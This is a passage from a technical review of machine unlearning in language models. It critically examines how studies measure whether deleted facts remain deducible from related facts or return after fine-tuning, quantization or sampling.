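$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus U^*) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus U^*|}$$

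Recall is the share of a minimal set that the model has forgotten, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of the facts outside that set that the model has kept.

| Facts the model loses | Can anyone deduce T? | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | yes | 1/3 | 7/7 |
| T, M | yes, from H and F | 2/3 | 7/7 |
| T, M, F | no | 3/3 | 7/7 |
| T, M, F, H | no | 3/3 | 6/7 |
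| T, M, F, Wyatt's birth year, Xavier's job | no | 3/3 | 5/7 |

Any recall below 1 means that someone can still deduce the target in at least one way, so recall doesn't measure degrees of safety. A model that loses T and M has a recall of 2/3, but anyone can still get Wyatt's name by asking about Xavier. The same holds for any set of facts and rules, because if nobody can deduce the target, the lost facts must include a complete minimal set, which makes recall 1.

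More rules make the minimal sets larger. For example, if a wife fact implies a husband fact, removing H is not enough, because H can still be deduced from the fact that Xavier's wife is Camila. With Wu and colleagues' full set of 48 rules, making a single fact impossible to deduce can require removing more than ten facts.

Finding the minimal set that best matches what a model lost can be too slow to do exactly, so an algorithm approximates it. The algorithm lists every combination of facts that implies the target and removes one fact at random from each. It does the same for the removed facts, since the rules might restore them, and then puts back any fact that didn't need to be removed. Repeating this with different random choices produced between 6 and 17 different minimal sets for more than half of the facts in the dataset. Since the algorithm can miss some sets, the measured recall may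 be a little too low.

The scores also depend on whether the rules are correct. Wu and colleagues list ten rules for deducing that someone is a person's child, and as printed, two of them also count a child's husband or wife as a child. The list omits the husband-and-father rule, which their opening example uses. The two odd rules may be misprints of that rule and its counterpart. But if the software applies them as printed, some of the routes in the test are not valid deductions.

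### Unlearning one fact in an invented family

Wu and colleagues chose 55 targets from the family facts in their invented data, five for each of 11 relations, and unlearned them one at a time. After each run they checked which of the 700 facts the model could still answer. They also varied the setting that controls how strongly each method unlearns, such as the number of training steps, to see how much accuracy was lost with each gain in recall.

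The table shows the average accuracy remaining when recall reached 0.8. The method in the last column, named Who's Harry Potter after the paper that introduced it, overfits a copy of the model to the target, then makes the original less likely to produce the tokens that became more likely in the copy.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vectors | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
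| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both scores with any model. Even with the best result, 0.77, the model lost more than 150 unrelated facts while forgetting one. A target with a recall of 0.8 can still be deduced, so a method that reached 0.8 on both scores would not necessarily have achieved deep unlearning. Forgetting the target alone was much easier, and gradient ascent did so with little loss of accuracy.

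The methods trained only on the target fact, so their training did not indicate which other facts to remove. The other facts in a minimal set disappeared as a side effect, probably because they resemble the target. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the two Llama models, accuracy was still above 0.8 for biographical facts but only about 0.6 for family facts. The experiment therefore tests whether unlearning one fact happens to damage the right related facts. It provides little evidence about how well the same methods would work if they were given a complete minimal set to unlearn.

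Wu and colleagues suggest that the larger models did better because they better capture how the facts are related. Training on one example may also just do less general damage to larger models.

### When the deduction is only probable

Outside invented families, few deductions are certain. Someone might work out who runs a company from reports that a certain person oversees its operations, attends its board meetings and signs its decisions, although none of these proves it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore replace the fixed rules with a judge, and they record how confident the model is in each fact. Their procedure has four steps:

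1. They choose a target that the model knows from YAGO3-10, a public database of more than a million triples built largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata.
2. Starting from the target's subject, they ask the model whether various relations hold between it and nearby entities in the database. The model answers Yes, No or Unknown.
3. They repeat this from each entity they reach, for chains of up to three facts, and keep only the chains that end at the target's object.
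4. They give the resulting facts to a more capable model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which rates from 0 to 5 how strongly they support the target. Its instructions forbid it to use any other knowledge.

A fact enters the collection only if Yes is the most probable answer and the entropy of the three probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, is at most 1. At that limit, the probability of Yes is between 50 and 77 per cent.

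The effectiveness score is the average proportional fall in the judge's rating, so a fall from 5 to 2 counts as 0.6. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also calculate the score when the judge is given only the target fact and the model's confidence in it. They tested 200 targets in 40 settings, which combined two models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), five unlearning methods, two formats for the training text and two ways of updating the weights.

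Once the judge could see the related facts, measured effectiveness was at least 20 per cent lower in 33 of the 40 settings, and more than 30 per cent lower in 27. One fact targeted for unlearning was that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. After unlearning, the model no longer assigned high confidence to this fact, but it still affirmed that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties, which owns Brookfield Place.

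The percentages make the gap look larger than it is, because many are calculated from scores near zero. Training Llama on random labels hardly worked, scoring 0.027 on the target alone and 0.007 with the related facts, yet that is a fall of 74 per cent. In the 12 settings where the score on the target alone was at least 0.5, the fall ranged from 2 to 31 per cent, with a median of 15. Even these falls may understate what selective unlearning would leave behind. In ten of the 12 settings, the model also changed its answers to more than a fifth of the neighbouring facts it should have kept, which probably removed much of the supporting evidence.

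Some of the gap also has nothing to do with deduction. One target was that the footballer Alexander Morten played for Wanderers F.C., and the supporting fact that survived, that he worked there, is close to a paraphrase. The judge is instructed to treat a near-synonymous relation between the same two entities as direct evidence, worth up to full marks, and the results don't separate such cases from real chains of reasoning. Other chains are weak. The model still affirmed that Bridgewater Township borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in Somerset County, New Jersey, but this doesn't prove that Bridgewater Township is in the same county, because neighbouring towns can lie in different ones.

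Wei and colleagues checked the judge against three PhD students on 50 targets and found a strong correlation. The disagreements suggest that the human scores are imperfect too. In one case the human score was 0 because the target itself was overlooked in a list of 47 facts. In another, the target was that Mooresville is in Iredell County, North Carolina. The human score was 4, based on a chain that puts Mecklenburg County inside Pineville, one of the county's own towns, and Pineville inside Iredell County. The judge rejected a similar chain and gave a 1.

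The Mooresville chain reaches a true conclusion from false premises. The procedure allows this because it treats the model's answers as true. But if enough of those answers are false, they will support false conclusions too, and an outsider couldn't tell which conclusions to believe. Rating some false targets in the same way would show how much of the apparent support is real.

The search in step 3 also relies on knowing the answer, since it discards every chain that doesn't end at the target's object. This suits an auditor who wants to know whether the evidence is still there. A stranger trying to identify Camila Flores's child would not know to ask about Wyatt Ross's father. They would have to ask about her husband, then about his children, and decide which of those facts mattered.

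### Cutting the supporting facts

If a model can still deduce a forgotten fact from related facts, one remedy is to unlearn some of those facts too. Wang and colleagues propose a procedure called DUMIC, which selects the facts to unlearn and then applies an existing unlearning method to them.

DUMIC first looks for chains of facts that lead from the target's subject to its object. For each entity along the way, it asks the model for related facts and notes the names in the reply. A reply contains only part of what the model associates with an entity, so DUMIC also uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that turns internal states into words, to find names missing from the reply. It then asks the model whether and how each of these entities is related to the current one. After the search, a language model discards the chains that don't support the target, and DUMIC keeps a remaining chain only if the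 original model can answer a multiple-choice question about every fact in it.

The last step is to break all the remaining chains at the lowest cost. Each fact $t$ has a cost $c(t)$, which is the model's confidence in it. Among all the sets of facts that break every chain, DUMIC chooses the one with the lowest total:

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} c(t)$$

This is called a minimum cut. Suppose the model can get from Camila to Wyatt through her husband Xavier, with a confidence of 0.9 that Camila and Xavier are married and 0.6 that Xavier is Wyatt's father. DUMIC would then unlearn that Xavier is Wyatt's father, the fact with the lower confidence, together with the target. If another chain ran through a daughter whose brother is Wyatt, DUMIC would have to break that chain too.

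A model's confidence in a fact is a rough measure of the fact's value. Relying on it favours removing the facts the model is least sure of. In this example, that means removing the identity of Wyatt's father, which may matter a good deal to Wyatt.

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on relationships from the seven Harry Potter books, using Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4-31B. They chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting chains as targets and compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets plus the facts DUMIC selected, and the targets plus every supporting fact the search had found. For Qwen, these sets contained 100, 236 and 616 facts.

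Their effectiveness score has the same name as Wei and colleagues' but doesn't use a judge. It takes the model's confidence in a chain to be its confidence in the chain's least certain fact, and measures how far that confidence falls. If the model gets any fact in the chain wrong, the chain counts as fully broken. The maximum score is 1. The score covers chains from a separate reference graph, including some that DUMIC never found. The columns on neighbouring facts give the share of nearby but irrelevant facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

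| Model and method | Chains broken: targets only | DUMIC | All supporting facts | Neighbours unchanged: targets only | DUMIC | All supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.799 | 0.926 | 0.963 | 0.885 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain training | 0.555 | 0.883 | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.891 | 0.613 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.552 | 0.690 | 1.000 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.000 |
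| Gemma, NPO with retain training | 0.387 | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.926 | 0.844 | 0.196 |

Unlearning every supporting fact broke the most chains but also did the most damage. Gemma's perfect score with gradient ascent is not evidence of successful unlearning, because that model also scored zero on a test of general reasoning, and a model that gets everything wrong breaks every chain. DUMIC avoided this collapse, and its best result is probably Qwen with NPO and retain training, where the score rose from 0.555 to 0.883 while the share of unchanged neighbours fell by less than 6 percentage points.

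Part of DUMIC's advantage comes from having more training examples. When Wang and colleagues enlarged Qwen's targets-only forget set to 236 examples as well, gradient ascent scored 0.871 with it, compared with 0.799 with the original set and 0.926 with DUMIC. Across the five methods tested, the extra examples account for between a third and three-quarters of the improvement. With every method, DUMIC still scored higher, by between 0.033 and 0.167, but it also changed more answers about neighbouring facts.

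The search took an average of 80 seconds per target on Qwen and 158 on Gemma. For 200 targets, that is about four and a half hours on Qwen and nine on Gemma, which is little time compared with retraining. The larger drawback is that the search misses many chains. On Gemma it found 1,376 valid chains, while a search of the reference graph found 2,794, and it found none for 7 per cent of the targets.

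DUMIC also worked less well with more targets. On Qwen, the average score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have covered the additional targets less well. A developer with thousands of deletion requests would need to know whether the decline continues.

### Has a model forgotten what others can deduce from it?

Everyone in this literature can agree that Camila's child is deducible from H and F. They disagree about whether that means the unlearning failed.

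The argument for calling it a failure is that the person who wanted the fact gone is still exposed. If a stranger can learn that Wyatt is Camila's child by asking two questions, she has gained very little from the loss of one fact. Wu and colleagues consider such an adversary, and Wei and colleagues require that even a strong one be unable to infer the target through direct or indirect questions. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* describes a case where a developer fully meets the retraining standard and the person's privacy still suffers. The developer trains a new model without one person's data, but the training data still covers many similar people. When a user gives the model that person's address and demographic details, the model generalises from the others and reveals something about the person's health.

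The opposing case rests on the classic definition of unlearning. As Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, this definition requires a model to lose only the additional knowledge it gained by training on the forget set. They call this narrower aim untraining, and they classify the deletion of personal data as untraining. On this view, a model that loses T and keeps M, H and F meets the goal, because a model retrained without T would also contain those three facts. Yet the retrained model would have a recall of only 1/3, so it would fail Wu and colleagues' test even though it is the ideal under the retraining standard.

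Triantafillou and colleagues reserve the word "unlearning" for the broader aim of removing a whole concept or behaviour. The ideal is a model that never saw any example of it, including examples outside the forget set. For Camila, this would presumably mean leaving out M as well as T, since both state that she is Wyatt's mother. Neither H nor F establishes this on its own, so both would stay, and T would still follow from them together. Deep unlearning therefore requires more than either of the two aims.

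Another objection is that the outsider supplies the reasoning. The model provides a marriage and a father, and the outsider infers Camila's child from these. Someone could make the same inference from a public register of marriages and births, and nobody would say that the register contains the conclusion. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) ask who is to blame if a harmless fact leads someone to a harmful conclusion. The objection has some force against Wei and colleagues' test, where o4-mini pieces together weak clues that an 8-billion-parameter model might never have connected. It has less force in the family example, because every adult already knows the rule, and none when a reasoning model draws the conclusion itself.

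The most practical objection to removing the premises is that they are worth keeping. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a toy world in which a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is something big and striped that gallops. A model can lose the concept of a tiger and still know about cats, size and stripes, so a user who describes a tiger in the prompt can restore the concept. Preventing that would mean removing "big" and "striped", and the model could then no longer recognise a zebra. Similarly, in the family example, that Xavier is Wyatt's father is a fact about the two of them, and neither asked for its removal. In DUMIC's results on Qwen, gradient ascent damaged neighbouring facts, reducing the share with unchanged answers from 88.5 to 74.5 per cent.

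Shumailov and colleagues argue that no unlearning method can do better than a model that never saw the forbidden material. They conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs, because even a model that never saw the material can reconstruct it. Their argument concerns dangerous or otherwise forbidden content, and they explicitly leave privacy aside. For someone like Camila, it suggests only that unlearning may be the wrong way to keep a secret.

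The retraining standard, however, doesn't determine what belongs in the forget set. The retrained model allows the deduction only because H and F were in its training data. If the developer adds H to the forget set, the retrained model can no longer supply the fact of whom Camila married, and with M gone as well, T no longer follows. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* makes the same point about Spiderman. A developer who removes only the copyrighted images they can identify leaves many images of people in Spiderman costumes, but removing everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would go much too far.

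It may also be out of reach for some common methods. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, consider two models that learned from the same datasets in a different order. Their proof covers a simple setting, linear regression with gradient ascent. If the models' weights differ by $\Delta_0$ before unlearning, then after $t$ steps they differ by

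$$\Delta_t = (I + M_U)^t \, \Delta_0$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the matrix $M_U$ depends only on the forget set and the step size. Any difference in the directions that the forget set covers therefore grows exponentially, and after enough steps at most one of the two models can be close to the retrained one.

Yu and colleagues found a similar dependence on order in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then made it unlearn one of them, a set of safety refusals. With gradient ascent on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the average log-probability of the refusals fell by 7.9 when the model had learned them first and by only 0.18 when it had learned them last. The result applies to methods that use only the forget set, such as basic gradient ascent and NPO, and not to those that also train on a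 retain set. A developer using these forget-set-only methods can't promise to match a retrained model, although the result doesn't make that model a bad standard. The result also doesn't favour deep unlearning, since the same methods failed that test too.

How often the two views conflict depends on what people ask to have removed. If Camila wants everything about her removed, then T, M and H all belong in the forget set, and F alone reveals nothing about her. In every child rule that Wu and colleagues print, each person in the conclusion also appears in a premise, so those rules can't produce a new fact about Camila once the model has lost every fact that names her. The two views conflict when someone wants a single fact removed and everything around it kept, as with all 55 of Wu and colleagues' targets. The health example is an exception because the user supplies the facts about the person,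 and changing the model's weights can't remove those.

A retrained model would help separate the two complaints, but none of the three evaluations includes one. If a fact is easier to deduce from an unlearned model than from a retrained one, the unlearned model fails by both standards. If it is equally easy to deduce from both, the unlearning method has worked, and anyone still unhappy with the result has to argue for a larger forget set. To make this comparison, Wang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues would have to pretrain a large model again. Wu and colleagues could fine-tune the same base model on 699 facts instead of 700.

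## Facts that return after further training

The tests described so far query an unlearned model without further training. A relearning test first trains the model a little more, then checks whether it can answer questions about the forgotten facts. Companies often fine-tune a model before using it, and anyone who downloads its weights can do the same. For example, after a customer trains the model on cookery questions, it might start naming Camila Flores's child again, even though nobody was trying to recover that fact.

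### What the training data may contain

Suppose a tester trains the unlearned model on the sentence "Camila Flores has a child named Wyatt Ross", and the model then names Wyatt. This is little evidence that the fact survived unlearning, because a model with no earlier training on either person would also learn it from the sentence. But if the tester trains the model only on facts about other families and it then names Wyatt, the name can't have come from the new training. The model couldn't have guessed the name either, so the information was still in the weights and the unlearning had only suppressed it.

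The facts used for further training should reveal nothing about the facts in the test. Leaving out the target fact isn't always enough, because the model might deduce it from other facts, such as who Camila's husband and Wyatt's father are.

Researchers have used three designs.

| Further training on | Example | What a returned answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| The whole forget set | the target fact itself | little, unless a model that never knew the fact learns it more slowly |
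| Part of the forget set | other forgotten facts, with the tested ones held out | the fact was still in the weights, if the training facts don't reveal it |
| Loosely related or unrelated data | facts about other families, or general text | the same, with less risk that the training taught the answer |

The earliest studies retrained models on the forget set itself and found that a small amount of training restored the knowledge. The experiments in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) used loosely related data instead. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these experiments, in which a model unlearned a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and then trained on GPT-written descriptions of the characters. The descriptions gave general facts, such as Harry's date of birth. Afterwards the model reproduced the passage.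 The choice of training text serves as the control, because nobody could reconstruct the passage's exact wording from such facts.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on 80 per cent of those facts, and tested them on the other 20 per cent. Xiao, Xu and colleagues use the same design in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). The two parts should share as little information as possible. One of Deeb and Roger's datasets, which consists of twentieth-century events and their dates, suits this design because knowing the date of one event usually gives little help in dating another. Deeb and Roger found that retraining restored 88 per cent of the accuracy that models had before unlearning, and that training on an unrelated subject such as chemistry could undo the unlearning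 of business questions.

### Four outcomes

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify unlearning by how much it damages and whether the damage lasts. If $E$ is a model's score on some test, they compare

$$\Delta_u = E_{\text{original}} - E_{\text{unlearned}}, \qquad \Delta_r = E_{\text{original}} - E_{\text{relearned}}$$

Forgetting is catastrophic if $\Delta_u$ is large on the retain set as well as the forget set. It is reversible if $\Delta_r$ on the forget set is close to zero, meaning further training has restored the original score. The aim of unlearning is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

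Most of the experiments use abstracts of scientific papers and computer code instead of questions about facts. The original model scored 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 per cent on the retain set. The table shows an example of each outcome, with scores before and after the further training.

| Outcome | Method | Further training on | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, not catastrophic | RMU, gentle | forget set | 48.9 → 79.8 | 58.6 → 64.6 |
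| Reversible, catastrophic | gradient ascent, moderate | forget set | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | gradient ascent, aggressive | forget set | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 |
| Irreversible, not catastrophic | WAGLE | part of the retain set | 37.8 → 46.9 | 55.9 → 58.3 |

Gradient ascent can therefore reduce a model's scores to near zero on everything and still leave damage that is easy to repair. A low score after unlearning doesn't distinguish this case from the one in the next row, where the damage was permanent.

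The apparent success in the last row was on an easier test. The other three models were trained again on the forget set, while the model unlearned with WAGLE, a method that changes only the most influential weights, was trained only on retain-set text. In the main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, and Xu and colleagues call the WAGLE result only "seemingly irreversible". WAGLE also lowered performance on the retain set by almost ten percentage points.

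Xu and colleagues acknowledge that precise thresholds between the outcomes are hard to set. They cite one NPO model as an example of mild forgetting that further training easily reverses, but its forget-set score was 71.6 per cent before that training and 71.2 per cent after it, well below the original 78.9 per cent.

Some relearned models did better on the forget set than the original model, scoring up to 83.8 per cent. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning may improve how a model organises the material. A simpler explanation is that the relearned models had just trained on the test material again. Giving the original model the same extra training would help decide between the two explanations.

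### Which data bring the facts back

Xu and colleagues compared three sources of training data on one model that had scored 0 on the forget set after a hundred unlearning requests. The amounts are percentages of the forget set's size, and the scores are forget-set accuracy.

| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
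| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Training on the forget set restores the score fastest by a wide margin, but with enough data even unrelated text restores most of it. Unrelated text may only have restored the model's general command of language, which gradient ascent had destroyed. That would raise its score on scientific abstracts whether or not it remembered those particular ones, so the recovery isn't clear evidence that the forgotten material was in the weights all along. A test of specific facts avoids most of this ambiguity, because a model can't produce the name Wyatt Ross through fluency alone.

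Researchers had often attributed the return of forgotten material to training on related text. BLUR, a 2025 benchmark, ranked training texts by how closely they related to the forgotten subject and found that closer texts restored more of it. Yoon and colleagues point out two flaws in this comparison. The sets of texts differed in size, so a model that trained once through each set received more updates from the larger ones. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. When they gave every set the same number of updates and used the best score reached during training, related texts lost most of their advantage. For the Harry Potter material, the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much as descriptions of Harry.

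This undermines the explanation by topic, but it is weak evidence that filler text brings back facts, because the score measures overlap in wording with the original model's answers. A model could regain some overlap just by returning to its old style of answering.

Their experiment on TOFU gives clearer evidence because an answer counts only if it contains an author's full name. The model had unlearned ten fictitious authors. The test questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the name. For example, the answer for an author born in Kuwait City in 1956 was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. One set used for further training had other questions about the same authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other set asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

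Yoon and colleagues measured similarity in form by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into another:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

Here $d$ is the smallest number of changes and $|s|$ is a sentence's length, so identical sentences score 1. On average, the questions about other authors' names scored 0.45 against the test questions, and the questions about the same authors scored 0.23.

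Training on questions about the same authors consistently restored fewer of the forgotten names than training on similarly worded questions about other authors. At one stage of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored no names even after long training, while the similarly worded questions restored them after a few updates. The unlearning method SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO, but training on the similarly worded questions restored them completely.

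The model already contained the other authors' names, so this training added almost no information, and none about the forgotten authors. The result is therefore strong evidence of suppression. The model had apparently learned not to answer a certain kind of question, and training on the same kind of question reversed this.

The conclusion that syntax matters more than topic is less secure, because the two training sets also differ in direction. The test questions and the similarly worded ones both go from a description to a name, while the questions about the same authors start with the name and ask for something else. Because of the reversal curse, a model that learns "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City" may be no better at naming the author born there. The same-author set could therefore have failed as much because of its direction as because of its sentence structure. That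 set also contained part of the tested link between name and birthplace, but in reverse order.

A fairer comparison would train one model on Al-Kuwaiti's other details and another on other authors' birthplaces, then ask both a question that starts with his name, such as where he was born. The birthplace training questions would still share the test question's relation and type of answer as well as having similar wording. Separating the effect of wording would require asking for other authors' birthplaces in very different words.

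Yoon and colleagues propose rewriting the forget-set questions in varied forms before unlearning. They report that this makes forgotten facts less likely to return, speeds up forgetting and does less harm to other abilities. The method makes sense under either explanation, because a model that has learned to refuse only one form of question is easy to retrain on that form.

### Why some changes are easy to undo

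Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why facts return, based on the model's internal states. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of states varies most. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant components accounted for most of the variation between states produced by the forget set, and many minor components accounted for the rest. Unlearning moved the states mainly along the dominant components. Further training then reversed those changes, often by more than 90 per cent, while the smaller changes along minor components largely remained.

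Their mathematical account uses a linear approximation of training. For component $k$, the share of the change that $T$ steps of further training reverse is roughly

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variation along that component and $c$ is a positive constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ is 3 for a dominant component, training reverses 95 per cent of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variation, the same training reverses 3 per cent.

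The formula assumes that the new training data vary along the same dominant components as the forget set. This assumption would fit the results on similar wording if sentences of the same form produce similar internal states. It might also explain why training on unrelated text sometimes restores the facts, since many kinds of text share these components.

A model's internal state can return to its old position along a dominant component without the model recovering any particular fact. The components with the most variation may reflect general properties, such as the type of question. If so, reversing the change along them would restore the model's tendency to answer, but the fact would return only if its details had survived elsewhere.

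To make unlearning last, Xiao and colleagues remove the dominant components from the model's internal states before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training targets the minor ones. In their tests, this helped only slightly on its own, but it helped more when combined with an earlier method that removes dominant components from the gradients, the signals that determine how training changes each weight. These results support the general idea, but targeting minor components doesn't yet solve the problem completely.

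### A method that mostly held

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) introduced JensUn, the method that also did well on the reverse questions in SUITE. They tested it on 100 facts from five historical topics, including the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials and the fishing disputes known as the Cod Wars. The answers are specific names, dates and places. A fact counts as remembered if the model correctly answers any of many paraphrased questions, so a low score is more convincing than it would be with one question per fact.

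JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea" to forget-set questions. It measures the gap between the model's output and that reply by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit. Ordinary refusal training pushes hardest at the start, when the refusal is least likely. If the model gives the next word of the refusal a probability of $q$, the size of the push on its token scores is $2(1-q)$ under an ordinary loss and

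$$q(1-q)\,\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

under JensUn's. At a probability of 0.001, these come to about 2 and 0.007. The gentle start avoids the sudden early damage that ordinary refusal training does, so the trainer can continue for longer without ruining the model.

Singh and colleagues then trained unlearned models on either 200 general questions unrelated to the forgotten topics or the retain set, which covers neighbouring topics. Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 76 per cent of the forget-set questions. The table shows what the models answered after the longer of two periods of unlearning. KL-Div is a comparison method that replaces JensUn's loss with an unbounded one.

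| Method | After unlearning | After training on unrelated facts | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| KL-Div | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 1 | 3 | 3 |

GradDiff seemed to have erased almost everything, but after training on unrelated facts, the model could answer 48 per cent of the questions. Fluency alone couldn't have supplied so many names and dates, so most of the facts it recovered must have survived the unlearning. Training on the retain set restored only a little more than training on unrelated facts, which is consistent with Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that a shared topic matters less than people assumed.

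RMU also resisted training on unrelated facts, with its score rising by only three percentage points, although it had forgotten less to begin with. JensUn's score barely changed in either test after the longer period of unlearning, but after the shorter period, training on the retain set raised it from 0 to 23 per cent. Longer unlearning didn't make GradDiff or KL-Div more durable, so the extra training can't be the whole reason JensUn held up.

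In a harder test, Singh and colleagues trained the JensUn model on the forgotten facts from two of the five topics and asked about the other three. The model correctly answered 3 of the 60 held-out questions after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. If the original model knew the topics about equally well, the original would have answered about 46 of the 60, so about a fifth of that knowledge had returned after 1,000 steps. Another test used only the 20 facts about the Salem trials. After training on 2, 5 or 10 of them, the model correctly answered 0 of 18, 1 of 15 and 1 of 10 held-out questions, respectively.

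This is the best evidence against the view that unlearning only suppresses facts. The result is far from the 88 per cent that Deeb and Roger found with other methods, though the models, facts and scoring all differ. But Singh and colleagues gave these harder tests only to JensUn. Without results for a method known to fail, such as GradDiff, it's hard to tell whether JensUn removed the facts or the test was poor at bringing them back. Long training on a handful of facts can also damage a model's memory of everything else. Giving the original model the same training and then asking it the held-out questions would show how many answers that training destroys.

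### Recovery without further training

Xu and colleagues also tried, without further training, to restore forgotten knowledge in the gradient-ascent model that scored 0. They paraphrased the inputs, put examples from the forget set in the prompt, and quantized the model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. None of these raised forget-set accuracy above 0.03 per cent, while further training raised it to 78.2 per cent. They conclude that only further training reliably restores forgotten knowledge.

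The August 2026 benchmark by Qian and colleagues seems to contradict this. It tests whether quantization or sampling brings back answers that the models no longer give. Testers normally take the most probable token at each step, but sampling draws tokens according to their probabilities, so less probable answers sometimes appear. Qian and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and counted the fact as recovered if at least one was right. The table gives the percentage of apparently forgotten answers that returned in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

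| Method | Sampling: single | Sampling: composed | Quantization: single | Quantization: composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.4 | 56.3 | 85.7 | 88.5 |
| NPO | 49.2 | 59.1 | 82.3 | 81.8 |
| Task vectors | 32.6 | 44.0 | 39.0 | 47.1 |
| PALU | 4.0 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 12.9 |
| RMU | 73.5 | 76.3 | 59.2 | 76.3 |
| AS | 78.1 | 66.7 | 55.9 | 49.3 |

The sampling figures look more dramatic than they are because one right answer in five tries counts as a success. A model with a 10 per cent chance of answering correctly on each try will do so at least once in five tries about 41 per cent of the time, so a result like the 42.4 per cent for gradient ascent is possible even if the model has become quite unlikely to give the right answer on any one try. A 10 per cent chance is still far too high for a model that has lost a fact like a person's name, though guessing could produce it on a question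 about a continent.

Extra tries can't explain the quantization results, because the quantized model answered each question once. After unlearning by gradient ascent, quantization restored 85.7 per cent of the single answers in Llama and nothing in the model that Xu and colleagues tested.

The most likely explanation is how far unlearning had moved each model's weights. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and both round to 0.3, the rounding cancels the change. A larger change, such as from 0.31 to 0.58, remains after rounding. Qian and colleagues tuned each method to forget without badly damaging the model, which favours small changes. The other model had gone through a hundred rounds of unlearning and collapsed, so its weights had probably moved further.

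Other results fit this explanation. In Llama, quantization recovered the fewest answers after PALU, which had also halved the model's performance on a reasoning test. RMU left reasoning almost intact, and more than half of the forgotten answers returned. But a model can resist quantization without collapsing. When Singh and colleagues quantized a JensUn model that still wrote about as well as the original, none of the forgotten facts returned. The two studies with conflicting results also used different models and material (scientific abstracts and code in one, questions about facts in the other), so only a test of the same model under gentle and severe unlearning could resolve the conflict.

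A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In Qwen3-32B, sampling brought back 90.8 per cent of the single answers that AS had suppressed, while quantization brought back none. Quantization might have failed to reverse the change or damaged the model further.

Across the three models and six methods, answers to composed questions returned more often than answers to single-fact questions in 28 of 36 comparisons. Qian and colleagues infer that unlearning blocks direct recall but leaves deeper connections between facts intact. However, some of their six reasoning structures produce questions that a model can answer by guessing or by logic alone, so those answers could return even if the model has not recovered the forgotten fact.

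### Teaching or revealing

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests add a good deal of new information to the model. The model may relearn a fact from such a test, so a correct answer doesn't necessarily show that unlearning failed. They recommend that tests add as little information as possible.

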